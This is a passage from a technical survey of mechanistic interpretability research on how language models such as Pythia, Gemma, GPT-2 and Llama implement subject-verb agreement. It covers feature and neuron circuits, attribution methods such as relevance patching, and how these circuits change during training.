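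Error nodes also make the count harder to interpret, because a circuit of 100 nodes may include several, and each can carry as much information as a whole vector of neurons. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without them. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a circuit could reach. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same pattern.

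The quality of the autoencoders partly explains this. Replacing one layer's residual stream with its reconstruction raises Pythia's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, compared with at most 0.05 for an attention output and 0.15 for an MLP output. Later layers also cannot recover what the reconstruction leaves out, because the residual stream is the only channel between layers. A substantial part of what the model needs for agreement therefore lies outside the features, in vectors that nobody has interpreted.

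### Whether people can read the features

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The raters saw the tokens on which a unit was most active, the predictions that changed most when the researchers ablated it, and example texts. Random features scored 52.8 on average, and random neurons scored 32.6. Among the 30 units with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause, the features scored 62.3 and the neurons 30.2.

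The scores clearly favour features, but 62.3 is not especially high. Features from another circuit in the same study, one that classifies biographies by profession, scored 81.5. Units for grammar might be harder to interpret than units for topics such as nursing. The gap might also be due to the raters, who often described features by subject matter ("text about politics") and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns". They were machine learning researchers from an online AI safety community, not linguists. Marks and colleagues suggest testing other instructions for raters to correct for this habit.

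### The circuit for agreement across a relative clause

The most detailed example is a circuit for choosing between "has" and "have" after phrases like "The girl that the teacher sees". Marks and colleagues set the threshold high enough to leave only 86 nodes, so that they could label every one. They sorted the nodes into three main groups.

Number detectors respond to the subject, "girl" or "girls". They make up more than half of the circuit and occur in the embeddings and in the MLPs and residual stream up to layer 4. A second, much smaller group responds to the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases, mostly in layers 2 and 3. Features in the last two layers promote either singular or plural verb forms.

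The subject's number reaches the verb along two pathways. In the simpler one, features that detect a singular or plural subject directly promote the matching verb form, whatever the verb. The other also uses the boundary features, some of which respond at "that", where the clause begins, and others at its end. At "sees", the last word of the clause, attention brings in information about the subject, which the verb-form features use to favour "has" or "have".

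The boundary features in the circuit must also vary with the number of the subject, so their label is incomplete. Both sentences of a pair contain "that" in the same place, so a feature that responded only to the start of a relative clause would have the same activation in both. The factor (a′ − a) would then be zero, and the feature would not enter the circuit. Features that mark the boundary in the same way for every sentence may still be essential, for example by directing attention to the right noun, but comparing minimal pairs cannot detect them, and mean ablation leaves them almost unchanged.

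The circuit also doesn't show which attention heads move the number to the end of the clause, because the autoencoder for a layer's attention works on the combined output of all its heads. The circuit does identify the information being moved, which in Gemma 2B took further analysis after patching had identified the head.

Gemma 2 2B has a similar circuit with 223 nodes and one extra type of feature. These features detect the grammatical number of a noun phrase's main noun, then stay active and promote matching verbs on every token until the phrase ends, most strongly at the last token. They resemble the units that hold the subject's number in the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied.

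### The unexplained four fifths

The 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, so it recovers about a fifth of the score that Pythia gains from information about the subject's number. Gemma's 223-node circuit also has a faithfulness of 0.21. Marks and colleagues aimed for a faithfulness just above 0.2 to keep the circuits small enough to label. They could find larger circuits that explain most of the behaviour, but they don't describe those in detail.

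The missing part could consist of hundreds of weaker number detectors and verb-form features that fall below the threshold. Adding them would raise the score without changing the account of how agreement works. The missing part could also include mechanisms of a different kind, and the test cannot distinguish the two cases. The damage from removing a few nodes doesn't distinguish them either. If the subject's number has to pass through several stages, breaking one stage ruins agreement, but keeping a handful of nodes at each stage may still transmit only a weak signal.

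Some of the shortfall may arise because the procedure scores each node separately, so it can miss nodes that matter only in combination. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a forum post, describes a method that learns which features to keep as a set. It reports that this was much more effective than applying a threshold to integrated gradients, and that one circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. That result comes from a much larger model with autoencoders at only some of its layers, so it does not show that Pythia's agreement circuit would shrink as much.

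Marks and colleagues also excluded the first third of Pythia's layers from the faithfulness scores, measuring only from layer 2 onward. They did this because components in the early layers mostly process particular words, and the test sentences contain words that did not occur in the sentences used to find the circuit. For example, a feature that recognises "girls" does not help when the subject is "secretaries".

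This is a reasonable choice, since a model has to learn from individual words which nouns are plural. But it means the scores only measure how well the circuit carries and uses the subject's number once the early layers have worked it out. Many of the number detectors are in those early layers, so the scores provide no evidence that these detectors work on new nouns.

### Shared features and the two mechanisms in GPT-2

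The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features. Many of the shared features respond to both "that" and prepositions such as "near". Pythia apparently processes both constructions in the same way, as a phrase that separates the subject from its verb, although grammars describe them separately. This is better evidence of reuse than shared attention heads would be, because the features have the same recognisable roles in both circuits.

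It is not conclusive, however. The subject is the second word in both templates, so the circuits might share features that depend on its position. Marks and colleagues compared the contents of the circuits. A stronger test would be to run one construction's circuit on the other construction with the rest of the model ablated.

The circuits for the two sentence types with adjacent subject and verb overlap less with these. They are simpler, with number detectors in the early layers feeding verb-form features in the later ones. Many of these features also appear in the larger circuits, so the difference in Pythia seems to lie mainly in the larger circuits' additional boundary features.

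Finlayson and colleagues had found a similar division in GPT-2 three years earlier, by patching one neuron at a time. They measured how each patch changed the ratio

y = p(wrong verb) / p(right verb)

and defined a neuron's effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1. If the wrong verb is a hundredth as likely as the right one and becomes a fiftieth as likely after the patch, the neuron's effect is 1. The layers where the strongest neurons lay depended on whether the subject and verb were adjacent, which led the researchers to propose two distinct mechanisms.

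To see whether different sentence types relied on the same neurons, they compared the 5% of neurons in each layer that had the largest effects for each type. Sentence types with similar grammar tended to share more neurons. In layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, the overlap closely followed a similarity measure that the researchers had built from features such as whether a sentence had a relative clause or an intervening noun. They chose that layer because it fitted best, so the match overstates how closely overlap follows grammatical similarity across the whole model.

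Finlayson and colleagues found this division into two mechanisms in Transformer-XL, which like GPT-2 predicts words from left to right, but not in XLNet, which learns to predict them in many different orders. In XLNet, the effects followed much the same pattern across layers whether or not other words separated the subject from the verb. They suspect that the varied word orders keep XLNet from developing a special mechanism for adjacent words.

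In their GPT-2 results, a single adverb was enough to produce the pattern seen when subject and verb are separated, even though an adverb opens no clause or prepositional phrase. Adverbs also strengthened GPT-2's preference for the right verb, while an intervening phrase with another noun weakened it. If Pythia behaves like GPT-2, it should handle "The kids gently" much as it handles "The athlete that the managers like", and features for clause boundaries could be only part of the explanation. The adverb sentences that Marks and colleagues left out would test this directly.

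## Agreement in Llama 3.1 8B: circuits of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B can be about as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder features. Earlier results on Pythia-70M had suggested that neurons were the wrong unit for explaining grammar, because 1,500 neurons explained only half of an ability that 100 features mostly accounted for. Arora and colleagues suspected that this comparison was unfair to neurons. They repeated the agreement benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with more than 100 times as many parameters, and got their result by measuring neurons at an earlier point in the MLP and estimating the neurons' effects with a better method.

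### Neurons before and after the output projection

A gated MLP, like those in Llama and Gemma, computes its output in two steps:

h = g(W_gate x) × (W_in x)

m = W_out h

The first line applies the formula for Gemma 2B's gated neurons to a whole layer at once, so each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. The second line, the output projection, multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector by the neuron's activation and adds up the results. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, h has 14,336 entries and m has 4,096.

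Marks and colleagues had used entries of m, and of other vectors like it, as their "neurons". Suppose a real neuron has an activation of 3 and the output vector (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, …). It adds (0.6, −0.3, 0.9, …) to m, changing nearly all of the 4,096 entries slightly, and thousands of other neurons contribute to each of those entries too. A circuit made of entries of h can include this neuron as one node, while a circuit made of entries of m needs a great many nodes to capture the same contribution.

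The entries of h form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats each coordinate separately, so rotating the vector would change what the network computes. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, representing a useful distinction in a single neuron can help the network during training. This doesn't apply to single entries of m, which no nonlinearity treats separately at that point.

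Switching from m to h made the circuits about 100 times smaller at the same faithfulness. Arora and colleagues found more extreme attribution scores among the entries of h, so the few highest-scoring entries account for more of the total effect. The highest-scoring entries of h are also spread throughout the model, whereas those of m are nearly all in the last two layers, so a circuit of real neurons shows more of the earlier steps.

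### Relevance patching

Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits when integrated gradients was the attribution method. Using relevance patching (RelP) instead closed the remaining gap. Arora et al. and Rezaei Jafari et al. developed RelP at about the same time by adapting an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs.

RelP starts with a normal run of the model on the sentence. Each nonlinear step in that run amounts to multiplying by some factor. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size, the activation function multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, and an attention head multiplies the vectors at earlier positions by its attention weights. RelP freezes all these factors at the values they had in the run and treats them as constants in a single backward pass. The score of a neuron is then

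score = (a − a′) × gradient of m in the frozen model

where a and a′ are again the activations in the original and the partner sentence, and m is now the logit difference.

One nonlinear step remains after the freezing, because a gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose the frozen factor is 0.9, the gate's input is 2 and the other input is 3, so the neuron's value is 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 5.4. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 5.4 for each, a total of 10.8, which is twice the neuron's value. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product, since otherwise every MLP on a path would double the credit that passes through it.

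The researchers use the frozen model only to rank the neurons. They test the resulting circuit on the unmodified model, so a bad ranking leads to a poor score.

RelP's ranking can be much more accurate than attribution patching's. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with true patching effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. In a separate benchmark of five tasks on Llama 3.1, with whole heads and MLP blocks as the units, RelP tied with the best version of attribution patching on average error.

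Freezing the attention weights also means that RelP doesn't measure a neuron's effect on where later heads attend. If a neuron marks the subject so that a later head will attend to it, its attribution score doesn't include that contribution.

On Pythia-70M's agreement circuits, RelP did as well as integrated gradients for features and slightly better for neurons, so the large gap between features and neurons remained. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the older kind of neuron; Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to activations inside the MLP. Better estimates alone therefore do not make neuron circuits small. Most of the improvement seems to come from measuring neurons before the output projection.

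### What 200 neurons can do

With both changes, about 200 neurons bring faithfulness close to 1 and completeness close to 0, averaged over the benchmark's four sentence types. Llama has 458,752 neurons, and each counts separately at every token position. The smallest feature circuits were no better, although Arora and colleagues allowed them to include error nodes.

Results from Gemma 2 make it less likely that the autoencoders in this comparison were too small to do well. They had only 8 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, compared with 64 times in Pythia. But in both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, neurons again gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs did and came close to autoencoder features. In the smaller model, increasing the number of features from about 16,000 to 65,000 made little difference.

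The 200 nodes are all MLP neurons, however, so the attention heads run normally throughout the test, even in the baseline where every neuron is set to its average. Some head has to carry the subject's number to the position before the verb, as L13H7 does in Gemma 2B, but the circuit doesn't include that head. The figure of 200 is therefore not directly comparable to the 100 nodes in Pythia's circuit, which had to cover attention outputs and the residual stream as well.

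The test sentences also follow the same four templates as the sentences used to find the circuits, so the high scores show only that the neurons handle other nouns.

Because minimal pairs are hard to build for most other tasks, Arora and colleagues also searched for circuits using only the original sentences, with zero in place of a′. Real neurons still gave the smallest circuits among the neuron-based options, and RelP still beat integrated gradients, whether the researchers replaced the ablated neurons' activations with averages or with zero. However, the sentences still came from templates, and the measure compared the two forms of one verb. Without a partner sentence, the method can also pick up neurons that are always active. In their work on other tasks, the researchers removed 12 such neurons by hand.

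### What the neurons respond to

Arora and colleagues examined the contents of a larger circuit, with 500 nodes, for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". For each neuron, they looked at the texts that activate it most and at descriptions that a language model had written from such texts.

At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons are mostly in the middle layers and tend to encode the noun's number. At "cars", where the model has to predict the verb, they are mostly in the last few layers and are related to the verb's form.

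Some neurons have easily described roles. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, including English abbreviations such as "EVs", and to a plural Russian adjective. Neuron 10537 in layer 29 responds just before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch, though also before some other verbs. These patterns suggest that parts of the mechanism serve more than one language, but the researchers inferred this from the texts that activate the neurons and did not ablate the neurons in Italian or Dutch sentences.

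Other neurons respond to specific languages, often one language when their activation is positive and another when it is negative. The highest-scoring neuron at "cars", number 11158 in layer 30, activates most positively on the English pronoun "it" and most negatively on Russian nouns and pronouns. Neuron 12056 in layer 19, which scores highest at the subject, activates negatively on English plural subjects such as "they". It activates positively, though less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese.

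One neuron can have two such different roles because of its gate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) points out that a gated neuron is strongly active only when its gate is open, whatever the sign of its value. A large positive value therefore requires an input that matches both w_gate and w_in, while a large negative value requires one that matches w_gate and the opposite of w_in. These two input patterns are nearly unrelated, since w_gate and w_in are nearly at right angles, but the neuron's effects on the output are exact opposites. In Gemma 2B's neuron 2069, the two signs have opposite meanings, plural and singular. In Llama's neurons they often do not, and Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating each neuron as two units.

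The automatic descriptions are often unhelpful. One neuron near the top of the list at "cars" is labeled "specific names of scholars". Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves, found phrases like "Chen and Sandino", and concluded that the neuron responds to the end of two nouns joined by "and". Such phrases take a plural verb, so it makes sense that the neuron is in an agreement circuit, but its role is hard to guess from the label. Another neuron's label is about production processes in the chemical industry, while the description of its negative side lists French verbs such as "pourrait" and "va", which are singular forms. Marks and colleagues' human raters had made the same kind of mistake, noticing topics and overlooking grammar.

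### Small circuits that are still hard to read

Llama's circuit is clean in that it has few parts, but researchers can't yet state a single role for each part. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

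Better labels would help, but labels are usually based on the words around the point where a neuron is most active, which limits how good they can be. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama and traced their activations back to the input. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. When a long clause separates the subject from the verb, the word that drives the activation may be much further back.

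Their remedy is to describe each neuron by the input words that drive it and the output words it promotes, and to group neurons that are similar in both respects. A language model then labels each group, and a second model tries to predict the group's behaviour from the label. On a geography task, these labels predicted which input words mattered about as well as human labels did (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and predicted effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler procedure, giving a language model the descriptions of individual neurons or features and asking it to form the groups. By automated measures, these groups are as interpretable as those made by people. Neither study examined agreement, and grouping by descriptions would carry over labels like "names of scholars".

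### Which features control the verb

Massive activations cause a separate problem for autoencoder features. These are a few enormous activations that occur in many models, often at the first token regardless of the text. They can make a single direction account for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer's residual stream. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders tend to reconstruct this direction from an arbitrary set of features that changes with each training run.

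In two dimensions, for example, an autoencoder can represent the vector (100, 0) by one feature along (1, 0) with strength 100. It can also use two features, along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), with strength 62.5 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Removing the first of these leaves (50, −37.5), whose second coordinate was zero in the original vector. This damage makes the feature look important to the model, although it carries no distinct information. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage on ordinary text had no counterpart in a second training run.

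To test whether such rankings select features that matter for grammar, Delisle and Tan built 32,000 agreement prompts from ten templates. They took the 50 top-ranked features at a middle layer, chose the five that did most to change the verb on a separate set of sentences, and copied their values from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. They counted an edit as successful if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and if copying values from a sentence in which only the distractor differed did not. They then repeated the test without any feature that pointed even slightly along the dominant direction.

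| Model | Standard ranking, five features | Corrected ranking, five features | Corrected ranking, one feature | Corrected ranking, five features at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 9% | 49% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 32% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 4% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65% | 65% | 64% | 79% |

In three of these models, the features that looked most important had no control over the verb. Gemma 2 2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, was unaffected. The third column has a more surprising result: one feature did almost as well as five. When Delisle and Tan moved the edits to the matching features of a separately trained autoencoder, the success rates stayed within about half a percentage point, so these features are not artifacts of a single training run. They closely resemble the signed number direction in Gemma 2B, a single quantity that sets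 the form of the verb.

The result does not hold for every model or task. In Pythia-160M, where the researchers edited only the last token, no edit worked. In a second version of the test, editing five features switched the verb in about 32% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B and in none in Pythia-6.9B, whichever ranking was used to choose the features. The same kind of edit worked much less often on the indirect object task, succeeding in at most 12% of cases in GPT-2 and under 4% in every other model.

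This problem probably does not undermine Pythia-70M's feature circuits. Marks and colleagues ranked features by their effect on agreement rather than by general damage, and a massive activation at the opening "The" is the same in both sentences of a pair. Their autoencoders also penalised the total strength of the features, which favours one feature with a strength of 100 over two whose strengths add up to 125. Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders with this penalty produce much the same top features in every training run.

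### What remains in favour of features

The case for learned features is weakest inside the MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the later layers of models from three families, about half or more of all feature activity came from near-copies of single neurons. Most of the features that reappeared in a second training run were such copies. After light fitting, a model that kept only the most active neurons matched the original model's word predictions more closely than one that used transcoders.

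Features still have some advantages over neurons. They reproduce the MLP's output vector more accurately, and they can represent very specific things. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a feature that responded to the exact phrase in 76% of cases, but almost never found such a neuron. This specificity may matter little for something as common as grammatical number. Features also keep their meaning better at moderate activations, which probably matters more. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as features when they are most active, but at moderate activations they respond to a mixture of things. A label based on a neuron's top examples may therefore not describe what the neuron does in an ordinary sentence about secretaries and cars.

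Features can also describe the residual stream and the attention outputs, which have no neurons. Neither has a privileged basis, so only a learned direction or feature can describe the subject's number as it passes from noun to verb. Features that copy single neurons are also much rarer in early layers, possibly because neurons there respond to more unrelated things. In Pythia-70M, many of the features that detect whether a noun is singular or plural are in those layers.

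## Agreement in Pythia-1B: how the circuit forms and shrinks during training

The agreement circuits in Gemma, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and Llama were all found in models that had finished training, so they don't show whether a model develops one way of choosing the verb or goes through several. Yao and colleagues followed agreement through training in Pythia-1B, a 16-layer model with about a billion parameters, and in ten versions of Pythia-410M. EleutherAI saved each of these models at 154 points over 143,000 training steps, so researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model at different stages of training. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine of the ten Pythia-410M models with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the training text.

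Yao and colleagues built minimal pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They used 400 pairs to find the important components and another 192 to test them. A pair counts as correct only if the model prefers the right verb in both sentences, so a model that always chose the singular would score zero.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The measure behind all their results is the agreement gap G, the average log probability of the verb that fits the original sentence minus that of the verb that fits its partner. It is positive when a competent model reads the original sentence and negative when it reads the partner. Two scores follow from it:

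necessity = (G(original) − G(ablated)) / G(original)

sufficiency = (G(original) − G(swapped)) / (G(original) − G(partner))

G(ablated) is the gap on the original sentence when the component is set to its average activation, and G(swapped) is the gap when the component is given its activation from the partner sentence. For example, the fully trained Pythia-1B has a gap of 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their partners. Ablating Yao and colleagues' final circuit lowers the gap to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Swapping the circuit's activations lowers the gap to −2.29, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96, or 83%.

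Necessity measures much the same thing as completeness, except that a high necessity score is good. Sufficiency differs more from faithfulness, because everything outside the circuit keeps running on the original sentence. A high sufficiency score means that the circuit can override the other components' contributions, but it might still be unable to choose the verb with those components ablated.

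### Accuracy settles before the neurons do

Up to step 512, every model assigns higher probability to singular verbs regardless of the subject, and all get less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1B gets 99.0% right and the median for the smaller models is 96.9%. By the end of training, accuracy falls to 94.8% for Pythia-1B and a median of 91.7% for the smaller models. Pythia-1B's errors late in training occur when the distractor differs in number from the subject.

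Yao and colleagues ranked the models' MLP neurons at the subject by relevance patching, which was also used to find the small neuron circuits in Llama. They then counted how many of the top-ranked neurons were needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. The counts are approximate because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them.

| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
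|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 5 | 477 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In every run except seed 4, the final set is less than a seventh of its size at step 2,000. The decline is uneven, and Pythia-1B's set is smallest at step 18,000. Most of the neurons in the smaller sets were already in the earlier, larger ones. All 21 neurons in Pythia-1B's set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them are also in the final set.

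Relevance patching may rank neurons less accurately in young models, which would also inflate the count. Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version of the score that also credits a neuron for its effects through later MLPs. With both versions, the top 16 neurons supplied less than a fifth of what a pool of 1,024 neurons added to the attention heads at step 2,000, and more than half at the end of training. However, both versions are forms of relevance patching.

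The count also covers only the subject's position, and some of the computation may have moved to other positions. The highest attribution score of any neuron at the last position, where the model predicts the verb, rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training. With a stricter threshold of 70%, Pythia-1B's count of subject neurons rises again late in training, which the researchers attribute to the model's growing reliance on neurons at the last position. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a bracket-matching circuit that also shrank, from 24 components to 13.

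Seeds 3 and 4 behaved differently from the rest. Van der Wal and colleagues had already singled them out for their unusual benchmark scores and sudden spikes in training loss. The neuron counts rebound at the same steps as the spikes, 83,000 in seed 3 and 123,000 in seed 4. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it, with little time left for the set of neurons to shrink again. Seed 3 kept the ability even though none of its 12 leading neurons at step 50,000 is among the 30 at the end, so a model can apparently replace all of its most important subject neurons and still get the verbs right.

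### From layer 15 to layer 13

The most important attention heads also changed during training. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues tested every head at the last position and scored it by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. At step 2,000, L15H7 scored highest in Pythia-1B at 49%, followed by L15H2 at 31%, and L13H7 was not yet in the top five. By step 8,000, L13H7 had reached 22% and L15H7 had fallen to 43%. L13H7 had the highest score by step 18,000 and finished at 67%, with L15H2 at 14% and L15H7 at 4%.

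The researchers tested which head a neuron acted through by swapping the neuron's activation, then repeating the swap while holding one head's input from that position fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the leading neurons acted mainly through L15H7. As L13H7 grew stronger, many of the same neurons began to act through both heads, and then mostly through L13H7. This was possible because any head in a later layer can receive a neuron's output.

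L13H7 also came to read the number from the preposition, while the layer 15 heads read it almost entirely from the subject. At step 8,000, swapping only what L13H7 reads from the preposition had almost no effect. By the end of training, the same swap had about half as much effect as swapping only what L13H7 reads from the subject.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) found a similar late change in the same model with a different method. It used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that learn one set of features for several checkpoints at once. In Pythia-1B's middle layer, a feature that responds to prepositions had almost no effect on agreement after 4 billion tokens (about step 2,000), but it did affect agreement after 286 billion. Several of the early features responded to particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded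 to whole classes, such as plural nouns for people. The model might have needed hundreds of neurons for agreement at first because each one recognised only a few words, but neither study tested the early neurons for this.

The move to layer 13 may have helped because neurons in layers 14 and 15 can act on the output of L13H7, whereas heads in layer 15, the last layer, leave little room for further processing. Yao and colleagues don't explain the move, and the smaller models did not all make a similar one. The leading head changed in six of the ten smaller models. The new one was in an earlier layer in three models, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. In the other four, the top three heads still changed between step 2,000 and the end of training.

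The smaller models ended up with broadly similar arrangements. Their final leading heads are all in the last third of the network, on average at about the same relative depth as L13H7. But the mechanism stayed more spread out in seeds 2 and 9, where the leading head scored only 34% and 32%. These two runs also needed the most subject neurons of any run without a loss spike.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

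Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit by hand for the fully trained Pythia-1B. They started with L13H7 and chose 21 candidate neurons, most by relevance patching and a few because their output matched the direction that encodes number. They then removed the three that made the least difference.

Ten of the remaining neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. Yao and colleagues tested them on 447 nouns in singular and plural form. The neurons are active on plurals but stay near zero on singulars and on words that are not nouns. Neuron 5060 in layer 9, for example, averages 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on other words. The researchers call these neurons amplifiers because they strengthen a plural signal that earlier processing has probably produced.

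L13H7 then carries the number to the last position. Its value output has 256 dimensions, but distributed alignment search found a single direction that accounts for the head's whole effect. That direction has a necessity and a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 67% and 68% for the whole head. The remaining 255 dimensions have slightly negative scores. Learned directions can exaggerate an effect, but this one exceeds the whole head by only three or four percentage points.

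The other eight neurons are at the last position, in layers 14 and 15. Three favour the right verb. Neuron 1160 in layer 14 is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", while neuron 4146 in the same layer is active after singular subjects and promotes "is", "was" and "has". The other five oppose the right verb, and ablating all five widens the agreement gap by about 25%. The researchers kept them in the circuit because they wanted to describe what the model does, even if that lowered the circuit's score somewhat.

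Gemma's gated neurons can distinguish singular from plural by the sign of their activation, but Pythia's neurons are not gated and cannot. Instead, the neurons at the subject activate for plural subjects and stay inactive for singular ones, while the last position has separate neurons for singular and plural.

The circuit's necessity of 78% and sufficiency of 83% are close to the limits for this route, which are the 83% and 88% scored by all of the roughly 115,000 MLP neurons in the same layers and positions. Yao and colleagues also replaced the activations of every neuron on the route outside the circuit with values from random sentences. The agreement gap stayed at about 3.5 or slightly above, even when the subjects of those sentences had the opposite number.

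Most of each score comes from the head, L13H7, which reaches 67% and 68% by itself. The 18 neurons add only 11 and 15 percentage points. They are useful mainly because they show where the head gets its signal and how later layers turn that signal into a choice of verb.

### New sentences and the adverb problem

Because the researchers found the circuit only on sentences with prepositional phrases, other constructions are a real test of it.

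| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause, "guard" as its subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause, "guard" as its object | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Simple | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| From WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |
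| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | not reported | 42% |

The circuit also works with words that the researchers had not used before, with a sufficiency of 82% for new subjects and 85% for new verbs. It reaches 85% on sentences like "At the office, the guard near the doctors", so the subject need not be the second word. The agreement circuits in Pythia-70M and Llama had not passed a test of this kind. The 80 WikiText sentences, taken from Wikipedia articles, are a more limited test because they vary the vocabulary much more than the grammar. They all begin with "The" and the subject noun, and most continue with a prepositional phrase.

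Activations from one construction can control the verb in another. When Yao and colleagues took the circuit's activations from a relative-clause sentence with the opposite number and put them into a sentence with a prepositional phrase, sufficiency was at least 95%. When the activations came from simple sentences, sufficiency in the other constructions was only 53% to 59%.

The circuit fails most clearly when an adverb comes between the subject and the verb. Pythia-1B handles these sentences well, with an agreement gap of 3.70. Swapping the circuit should reverse the gap but only reduces it to 0.56, so other components must be carrying much of the number information. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons at the last position work only right after a noun phrase. The phrase doesn't have to end in a noun, since the circuit also works after "The guard that the doctor liked", but it may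 have to be the complete subject, with nothing between it and the verb. If so, the ten subject neurons and the head might still work as usual when an adverb follows, but pass the number to different neurons, which nobody has yet looked for.

### Parts outside the circuit

Yao and colleagues present the circuit as only part of the agreement mechanism. They leave out the MLP in layer 0, the first layer, because ablating it at the subject does too much general damage. Doing so raises the model's loss on the correct verb by 0.82, whereas ablating layer 5 makes almost no difference. The researchers think layer 0 may work out from the noun itself whether it is singular or plural. If so, the circuit explains how the model passes on the noun's number but not how it recognises it, the same gap that Marks and colleagues left in their account of Pythia-70M by excluding the early layers from their scores.

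The circuit also omits two parts of the route. It leaves out L15H2, which still carries some of the signal, and it includes no neurons at the preposition, although L13H7 reads from that position. Choosing the neurons involved several judgement calls, so the exact number 18 means little. The finding that the set of subject neurons shrinks is more reliable, because it comes from applying the same procedure to every checkpoint.

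### Whether agreement has one mechanism

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had already found that circuits change during training. They searched Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the circuits of heads and MLP blocks used for agreement and three other tasks. Heads often lost a role while others took it over, but the algorithm stayed the same. In Pythia-160M, for instance, head L4H6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion.

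Tigges and colleagues' evidence about the algorithm comes only from the indirect object task, in which a model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the last group produces the answer, mainly by copying "Mary". At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the effect at each step of the algorithm passed through the expected kinds of head. The shares stayed fairly steady, generally above 50%, even as individual heads changed roles. For agreement, they report only learning curves, circuit sizes and how many components the circuits at different checkpoints share.

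The later results for agreement fit their conclusion if the algorithm is described coarsely enough. From step 2,000 onwards, neurons at the subject register its number and a late head carries it to where the model predicts the verb. At a finer level, the algorithm changed, because L13H7 began to read from the preposition as well and neurons after it took on a larger role. Even the indirect object circuit is not always stable. Li and Subramani found that in OLMo-2-1B, another open model, its necessity by their own measure was 50 to 70% for most of training, then dropped to between 9 and 13% after a final phase with curated text and a falling learning rate.

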